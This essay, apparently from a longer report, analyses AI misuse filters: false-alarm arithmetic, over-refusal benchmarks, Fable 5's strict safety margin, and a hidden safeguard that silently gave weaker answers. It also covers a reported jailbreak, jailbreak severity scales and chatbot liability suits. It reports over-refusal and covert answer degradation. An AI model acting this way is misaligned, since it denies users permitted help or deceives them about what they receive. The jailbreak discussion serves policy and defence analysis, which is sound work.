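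Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Compared with the first setting, it stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or over 11,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. The first setting blocked about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped. This ratio usually rises as a filter gets stricter because the harmful requests that still get through look the most innocent.

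Whether 11,000 is too many depends on what each error costs. A developer trying to keep the total cost low would block a request when

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

Here *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, *H* is the expected damage from answering a harmful request, and *C* is the cost of blocking a harmless one. If *H* is $10,000 and *C* is $1, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, *H* may be so large that it makes sense to block most requests on the subject. But *H* contains the same guessed terms as the formula for added harm, and *C* is also hard to measure.

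### Refusals on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate on live traffic of 0.38% for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, a 2025 figure, and 0.05% for the newest version. They measured the newer rate in December 2025 with a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real requests without affecting the answers.

The newest version refuses about a third less than the researchers' own rebuilt copy of the older design, which refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is much smaller than the nearly eightfold drop it appears to be. The newest version also refuses slightly more than the two designs in between, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. Here too, the researchers largely chose the refusal rate. For several of the filters, they set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and then compared how well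 the filters resisted attacks.

The block rates on live traffic include both correct blocks and false alarms. A filter that blocks 0.05% of requests blocks 500 in a million. If 100 of the million were harmful and the filter caught them all, 400 of its 500 blocks would still be false alarms.

An average block rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are blocked. If one request in 200 concerns biology or chemistry and all the blocks fall on those requests, an overall block rate of 0.05% means the filter blocks 10% of them. A working chemist might then be refused every day, even though most users would never notice the filter.

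### Risk and over-refusal across models

Benchmarks can test the borderline cases directly. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs 500 expert-written harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with harmless prompts on similar subjects. One harmless prompt is a request for the history of a famous 1950 robbery. The team tested 26 models. To calculate the risk score in the table, they checked each model's answers against a checklist of dangerous content and averaged the share of items the answers contained.

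| Model | Risk score on harmful prompts (0 to 100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate as 0.06%, which must be a slip, since a single refusal among 500 prompts is already 0.2%.)

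Models that refused more harmless prompts generally gave less dangerous help, but some did better than others on both measures. OpenAI's o1 came within eight points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score while refusing about a quarter as many harmless prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did relatively badly on both. Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused far fewer harmless prompts than 3.5 but gave riskier answers. Knight and colleagues found that the Claude 4 models struck a better balance. So a developer can improve the trade-off, but one that wants fewer refusals quickly may accept more risk instead.

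The harmless prompts all concern sensitive subjects, so these refusal rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get refused. The benchmark also uses single prompts, so it doesn't test attackers who adapt.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic chose a strict setting for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filters block even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this band much wider than in any earlier launch. In biology, the filters blocked almost every question, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic expected this to frustrate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

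The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9 and a disguise lowers its score to 0.4. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the disguised request through, but one with a threshold of 0.2 blocks it. At the stricter threshold, a weak jailbreak works only on requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. A disguise that lowers the score to 0.1 gets past both thresholds, so strictness helps least against the most skilled attackers.

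For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Fable 5's filters at relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Meant to block all |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them, writing code that exploits a flaw | Meant to block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
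| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Not meant to block, but some false alarms |

A blocked request usually goes to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Someone with a harmless question therefore still gets an answer, which reduces *C* and makes a stricter threshold easier to justify.

One of Fable 5's safeguards was hidden from users at launch. The model's system card, in which Anthropic reports on its tests and safeguards, described limits on help with building advanced language models. The blogger Willison (2026) quoted the passage, in which Anthropic said that Fable would give weaker answers without telling the user or switching models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison reported on 11 June that the company had apologised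 after an outcry and made the safeguard visible.

Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But each false alarm does more damage, because a person who receives a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to distrust it or complain.

Fable 5's filters then got stricter. After the US government forced the model's withdrawal over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Anthropic says the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, so users face more false alarms in exchange for protection against a fairly minor failure. They had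 already found the first version too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

Later updates made the filters trigger less often. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter with more detailed rules about what to allow, and biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its own tests. It said only that the new filter still generally catches harmful and research-level content. It published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from a looser one. Most of the newly allowed questions concern everyday health and schoolwork, so the added risk is probably small.

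Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a similar change for cybersecurity, with about 60% fewer interventions per session in the company's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though it still may not write code to exploit them.

### Who pays for false alarms

Stricter filters would hinder security professionals because much of their work looks like crime. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems, asks for the same help as a criminal hacker. The tester has permission, but a filter can't check that.

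One of Anthropic's benchmark results gives a rough idea of how far stricter safeguards might lower a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos's are looser for approved professionals. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but it reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points on a related one, so chance could account for much of the gap.

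Biologists lose more from strict filters. Fable 5.1 still sends research questions in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology or drug development. Dangerous and useful research can be hard to separate. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

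Anthropic also charges users for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, including those blocked by the biology filter, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It does this to make coordinated attacks more expensive, and only in the categories with the lowest false alarm rates. It doesn't give those rates, and when few requests are harmful, even a low rate can mean that most of the people charged did nothing wrong.

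Blocking a person in crisis can be a bad response even when the filter has flagged them correctly, so a stricter filter alone doesn't help them. A sensitive detector can still be useful if it only changes the kind of answer people get. A novelist flagged by mistake is then barely affected, perhaps seeing a hotline number they don't need.

### Do refusals cause harm?

Refusals plausibly do harm beyond annoying users. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers do from finding software flaws, and says the US government shares this view. If so, a filter that blocks the search for flaws leaves some systems less secure. Anthropic evidently took this argument seriously, since it lifted the restriction on searching for flaws in Fable 5.1.

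But this is still an argument about what probably happens. Anthropic counts fallbacks and Knight and colleagues count refusals, and neither count shows whether a flaw went unfixed or a medicine was delayed because a chatbot declined to help.

The harm of a refusal, like the harm of an answer, has to be measured at the margin. A defender whom Fable refuses can use Opus or another company's model, and loses only the difference in quality. When other tools do the job as well, refusing does little harm to honest users, but it also does little to stop criminals. Refusals do the most good and the most harm when a model can do something that nothing else can. *C* and *H* are also most uncertain then, because nobody has yet seen what people do with the new ability.

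### Vetted access

A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by checking who its users are. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. It checks applicants and loosens the filters in their field, but keeps its other safeguards in place.

Vetting works by changing the base rate. Imagine that criminals send one in 100 of the public's requests for code exploiting a flaw, but only one in 100,000 of the requests from approved testers. With *H* at $10,000 and *C* at $1, answering a public request causes $100 in expected damage, so the developer should block it. Answering an approved tester causes only 10 cents in expected damage, so the developer should answer. Without vetting, the developer has to use the same threshold for both groups.

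The gain from loosening filters for approved users depends on how well the checks work, and identity is easier to check than intent. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in those programmes may have real degrees and laboratories. Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves. The criminals who used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks would have got much more from a key with loosened filters.

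Access is also limited to a set of US organisations for Mythos 5.1 so far, though Anthropic plans to expand it abroad. A hospital security team in Europe may need the help just as much. Extending checks to everyone would be hard. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to shut out every user because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Vetting also doesn't help someone in crisis, who is unlikely to apply for a verification programme before asking for help.

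## How much does a jailbreak matter if other models give the same help?

A filter that blocks an attacker prevents no harm if he gets the same help from another model, and a jailbreak does little damage if it only unlocks what other models already provide. Anthropic and the US government clashed over this in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department put both models under export controls after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The department lifted the last controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

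### What the jailbreak unlocked

According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration.

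That is a strong result if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic's post doesn't describe the set-up. A flaw is much easier to find in a short piece of code known to contain one than in a large program. If Anthropic pointed the weaker models at the right code, their success is little evidence that they could have found the flaws alone.

Outsiders partly support Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that over 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models are good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, and named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that can do the same. Their argument is about the models' general abilities and does not replicate Amazon's test. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI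 rulebook* also judged the jailbreak "minor" at most, but admitted to knowing very little about the details.

### The government's reasons

The government's account comes mostly from letters, one hearing and unnamed officials. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, who feared that attackers could use the jailbreak for cyberattacks. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. That stake gives Amazon little financial reason to exaggerate the problem, though it also sells its own models.

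An administration official gave a slightly different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken *Mythos*. Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so a jailbreak that removed all of Fable's would give the public something close to Mythos. Officials may therefore have worried less about the flaws Amazon found than about what else the technique could unlock. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

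The dispute was partly about procedure. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and officials complained that the company went ahead before the government had set up a clearinghouse to review new models. The export order is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous anyone thought the jailbreak was.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether Kessler's bureau had done the analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and didn't need one.

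CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, the company being assessed, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment doesn't establish how much the jailbreak would have helped an attacker. Strong safeguards can still leave a worrying residual risk if the model behind them is dangerous enough.

Commerce partly relaxed the order on 26 June. After evaluating "diversion risks" (the risk of a product reaching people who shouldn't have it), it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic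 AI Models*.

### The case for counting only the difference

Anthropic's defence is that only the harm Fable 5 adds, its marginal risk, should count. One factor in the formula for added harm is the extra chance of harm from an answer. If a criminal can find the same flaw with Kimi K2.7, that extra chance is close to zero, and so is the added harm, however often the jailbreak works. Blocking the help would then do almost nothing to stop criminals, and defenders would lose a tool.

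A jailbroken model has to be compared with other tools the attacker could actually use. Kimi is a better comparison than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 because anyone can run it and train away its refusals. The safeguards on the other two might stop an attacker, so their ability to find a flaw doesn't show that an attacker could get them to do it.

The comparison also depends on the user's expertise. An expert may gain nothing from a jailbroken model that saves a beginner months of study, so evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same answer if they have different users in mind.

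### Problems with a moving baseline

As models improve, the tools available for comparison improve too. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious because no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak today would add nothing because every scanner detects it. That reasoning makes sense for a flaw that defenders have had years to fix, but less sense for an ability such as writing new malware, which remains harmful when a second model acquires it.

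Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack, and each new model makes him 1.1 times as likely to succeed as the best model before it did. After ten releases his chance is 2.6%, though no single release added as much as a quarter of a percentage point and each developer could describe its own contribution as marginal.

The argument can also excuse companies for harm that their chatbots cause together. In the earlier fraud example, 1,000 people commit 20 frauds with a chatbot's help and five without it. Now suppose two companies offer equally helpful chatbots with no safeguards. Withdrawing either one leaves 20 frauds, because its users switch to the other. Each company can correctly say that its chatbot adds no frauds, but withdrawing both would prevent 15.

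Marginal risk can still guide decisions if the baseline suits the decision. A developer deciding which of two jailbreaks to repair first should compare them with the tools available that week. Someone asking how much harm AI does overall needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, calls the "baselining challenge" an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

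### Two scales for severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

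Evaluators score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The sum of the scores determines its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, evaluators can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. Unreliable output also reduces an attacker's gain, because sorting good results from bad still takes expert judgement.

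If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks rates CJS-0 under this scale. That rating may be correct, but Anthropic helped write the scale after the event, so the rating is not independent support for its account.

In November the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has the same four dimensions under slightly different names. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each:

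| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a highly skilled person | A novice can use it to run an automated attack |
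| Ease of discovery | Needs a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Evaluators add them to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain is the dominant score and sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and developers should still handle it through their ordinary policies. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

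### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose someone finds a way to make a chatbot search web applications for security flaws that it would normally refuse to look for. In a test with 100 planted flaws, the best freely available model finds 10, the jailbroken chatbot finds 30, and the same chatbot without safeguards finds 50. Under the Forum's framework, an evaluator might score it like this:

1. Capability gain is 2. The chatbot clearly beats the alternative but falls short of what it could do without safeguards.
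2. Capability scope is 1. The technique works on many web applications, but it can't get the chatbot to write malware or do anything else unrelated.
3. Ease of deployment is 1. An experienced user has to adjust the prompts for each target.
4. Ease of discovery is 3, because the finder has posted the method on social media.

Severity is 2 + 1 = 3, likelihood is 1 + 3 = 4, and the total is 7 out of 12. The middle scores require judgement, and another evaluator could reasonably give the gain a 1. If the technique had been very expensive to find and nobody had published it, the discovery score would be 0 and the total 4.

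Six months later, an open-weight model also finds 30 of the 100 flaws. The gain drops to 0, and because the gain limits how high the rating can be, the rating drops to the lowest level even though the other three scores still add up to 5. The chatbot still gives the same help as before. The lower rating is sensible for a developer with a queue of jailbreaks to repair, but the danger to the owner of one of those web applications has grown, since attackers now have two ways to find the flaws.

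### Criticisms of the scales

Adding scores is a crude way to combine them because very different jailbreaks can get the same total. Suppose two jailbreaks both score 2 for gain and 1 for deployment. One works for several unrelated kinds of attack but is extremely hard to find, so it scores 3 for scope and 0 for discovery. The other works on a single target and anyone can look it up, so it scores 0 for scope and 3 for discovery. Both total 6, but a hostile government might use the first for months, while the second might damage only one website. The scores can help sort reports, but they are not estimates of expected harm.

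Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, object in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers grade jailbreaks in their own products, often with unpublished criteria, and gain from understating the severity. They support Anthropic's draft but want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. A shared scale would make understatement easier to spot, but only if outsiders see the evidence behind the scores. Capability gain, the score that can end the assessment, is also the hardest to check from outside because it depends on comparison tests that the developer usually runs itself.

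Anthropic's draft also puts more weight on help for experts than help for beginners. This makes sense for the most dangerous attacks, which beginners can rarely carry out. But there are far more beginners, and someone with basic coding skills has already used Claude to write and sell ransomware. In the formula, helping many people a little can add as much harm as helping a few people a lot.

According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft instead thinks developers should judge an incident more by its consequences, such as whether someone got into a system without permission, than by the technique. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that can open a company's files than in a chatbot that only writes text. Both scales rate the jailbreak, so a business using such an agent still has to work out its own risk.

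0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, takes nearly the opposite approach to other models, giving a jailbreak *more* points if it works on several companies' models. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 25% of the score on the share of companies affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how many subjects the technique works on and 30% on how good the answers are. In its example, a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and gets answers rated at 80% scores 6.95 out of 10. If it affected all five companies and all ten models, the score would rise to 8.4. On a scale based on capability gain, each company might instead argue that the gain is zero because the other four give the same help. That could leave no company taking responsibility for a technique that defeats all their safeguards. Evaluators could prevent this by counting another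 model's help in the baseline only if people can get it without a jailbreak.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

When one model refuses, an attacker can try another. FAR.AI found a more than hundredfold difference in the cost of breaking leading models, and concluded in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can reach. Its tests show how easy switching would be, but not how many attackers switch. Some probably give up. Similarly, when one opioid became harder to misuse, some users stopped and others changed drugs.

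Suppose 1,000 people ask a well-protected chatbot for help with a crime, and its safeguards stop 950 of them. If 60% of those 950 then try a weaker chatbot, and it helps 80% of them equally well, 456 get the help they wanted. The company can truthfully report that its safeguards stopped 95% of the people who asked, but they kept help from only 494, about half of the total.

If the second company adopts safeguards as good as the first's, only about 29 of the people who switch get help, so roughly 430 fewer succeed. If the first company instead makes its own safeguards perfect, it stops the other 50 people, but 24 of them get help from the weaker chatbot, so only 26 fewer succeed. This is a good reason for regulators or customers to press the weakest developers hardest, and for the strongest developers to share what they know.

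Harvard computer scientist Stephen Casper told Will Knight's AI Lab newsletter that a major misuse incident in the near or medium term would "almost certainly" involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. This is plausible for an attacker who wants help that many models can give. It is less convincing where only the best-protected models are capable enough, because the attacker can't get the same help from a less protected one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI's fixed attacks had failed to break.

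The gap between leading companies persists in newer models, though the latest figures come from a different kind of test. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance, at least one of ten would succeed about 13% of the time with Astra and 44% with Neon. Variation between requests would lower both figures, but an attacker who could use either model would still start with Gemini.

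### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. Once an open-weight model can do everything a criminal needs, better filters on Fable 5 won't stop him if he can run that model. Until then, the filters delay him by roughly the time open-weight models need to catch up.

The evidence on that delay is thin. The security experts wrote in their open letter that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, but they were arguing for an end to the controls, and "months" could mean two or ten. Anthropic's tests showed no delay for the flaws in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 found them too. Yet Anthropic also claims Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If both claims hold, other models have caught up on simple tasks but not on the hardest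 ones, so a single figure for all of cybersecurity would be misleading.

Anthropic's filters are meant to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic considers it beneficial to let the model find the rest. The filters should therefore block less as open-weight models improve, and Anthropic has to keep testing those models to know what to allow.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it to run the strongest model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds before attackers have anything comparable. The official who wanted the models locked down while the government hardened its systems was asking for this kind of delay. However, the order could only delay attackers' access to abilities that Mythos alone had, and while Anthropic kept both models offline, the companies that were supposed to be fixing their software also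 lost access to the strongest model.

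## How do courts treat misuse that a developer could foresee?

Courts decide whether a developer should pay for a particular injury, whereas a risk analyst adds up the harm a chatbot does across all its users. American courts have long experience with products that people misuse, but very little with chatbots. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. None of the prominent ones had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so most accounts of harm from chatbots are still allegations.

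Most of the suits rest on state law, which varies, and many claim both negligence and strict product liability. For negligence, the injured person or their family must show that the company was careless, while strict product liability requires them to show that the product was defective, however careful the company was.

### Duty and foreseeability

A company is negligent if it owed someone a duty of care, failed to meet that duty, and caused an injury as a result. Courts are more likely to find a duty when the injury was foreseeable. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court held the station liable because it could have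 predicted that young listeners would race, even though it had told nobody to speed.

Developers can hardly claim they never expected misuse, since they build safeguards against it. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter that mentioned at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The harder question is whether a company must foresee that a particular user will do harm, or only that some user will.

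Account monitoring can give a company that specific knowledge. People normally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a woman and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

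Several plaintiffs say OpenAI had a similar warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, that an employee restored it the next day, and that OpenAI did nothing after she reported him.

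In another case, OpenAI's staff had flagged the account of a person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the authorities (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). People who were present at the shooting filed 30 complaints in September, alleging that executives put the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has decided whether the duty in *Tarasoff* extends from a therapist with one patient to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

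### Defective design

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) concerned a woman whose ankles broke when a wheel collapsed towards her feet in a crash. California's Supreme Court said the test suits only failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as a car exploding while it idles at a stoplight. It did not suit this crash because few drivers know how a wheel should behave in a particular collision.

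A jury probably needs no expert to decide whether a chatbot used for homework help should encourage a 16-year-old to kill himself. It is more likely to need expert testimony to decide how well a filter should withstand hundreds of reworded requests, because that is a technical question.

The other test compares the design with a safer one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, adopts this test in section 2. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man hurt while operating a loader on sloping ground argued that it should have had stabilising supports. California's Supreme Court let plaintiffs use either test. It also ruled that once plaintiffs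 show the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

A plaintiff in California doesn't have to prove that a better chatbot was possible. Florida's Supreme Court also declined to require proof of an alternative design in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Most of the prominent chatbot suits are in these two states.

Under comment p to section 2 of the Restatement, courts should consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether a maker should have chosen a safer design, but some behaviour is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that the maker can ignore it. The comment gives the example of a student who stands on the top bar of a chair's back to reach a shelf.

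### Misuse and other people's crimes

A maker usually isn't liable when someone is injured by using its product in an unforeseeable way. In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Company* (1984), a woman had shut herself in the boot of her car intending to die, changed her mind and remained trapped for nine days. She argued that the boot should have opened from the inside. A federal court in New Mexico ruled for Ford, because the company could not have foreseen this use and the danger was obvious.

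OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee suicidal people using ChatGPT, since it estimates that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning while using it. The danger is also less obvious than that of getting trapped in a locked car boot, because a person with delusions may not realise that a chatbot is reinforcing them.

When someone commits a crime with a product, its maker can argue that the crime is a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the causal link between the maker's conduct and the injury. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser allegedly used in the bomb, arguing that it could have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). It reasoned partly that such a bomb was so hard to build that few people could do it,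 so the manufacturer had no reason to foresee the crime.

A chatbot that explains the difficult steps weakens that reasoning. If a developer's own tests suggest that its model could give beginners meaningful help with a weapon, a plaintiff can argue that the developer foresaw a larger number of capable criminals. The developer can still argue that its help made no difference, because a dangerous answer may be available from a search engine, whereas someone has to supply fertiliser.

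### *Garcia*: a ruling and a settlement

Only one of the best-known cases has produced a substantial ruling on these questions. In that case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her son killed himself at 14. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users like her son, with chatbots that posed as real people.

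In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a federal court in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. She ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and of ways to report problems, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*.

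Conway held that Google, a co-defendant, could be liable as a component maker because it had contributed technology to the app. This could matter to companies whose models power other firms' chatbots. She also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage", because the companies hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) cites these parts of the ruling.

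This was a ruling on whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before the court examined the merits. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### *Raine*: the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from seeking help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI already had the means for a safer design.

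OpenAI denied liability in its November 2025 answer and argued that, to the extent the harm could be said to have a cause, it was partly Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited self-harm and bypassing the safeguards. The company claimed that he had broken these rules and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use is a weak argument that the misuse was unforeseeable. A company that forbids something in writing has thought of it, and teenagers predictably ignore terms of use. The claim that Adam got around the safeguards is stronger, because comment p can excuse a maker for not preventing someone from deliberately defeating a guard. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the Raines can argue that persistence was enough to get past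 them. Even if a jury partly blamed Adam, California law would normally reduce the damages rather than eliminate them.

The case is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which a San Francisco judge is managing together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge granted the request to combine 12 suits in February. MLex calls them all wrongful death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion, in which the plaintiffs counted five wrongful death claims among the eight suits it covered.

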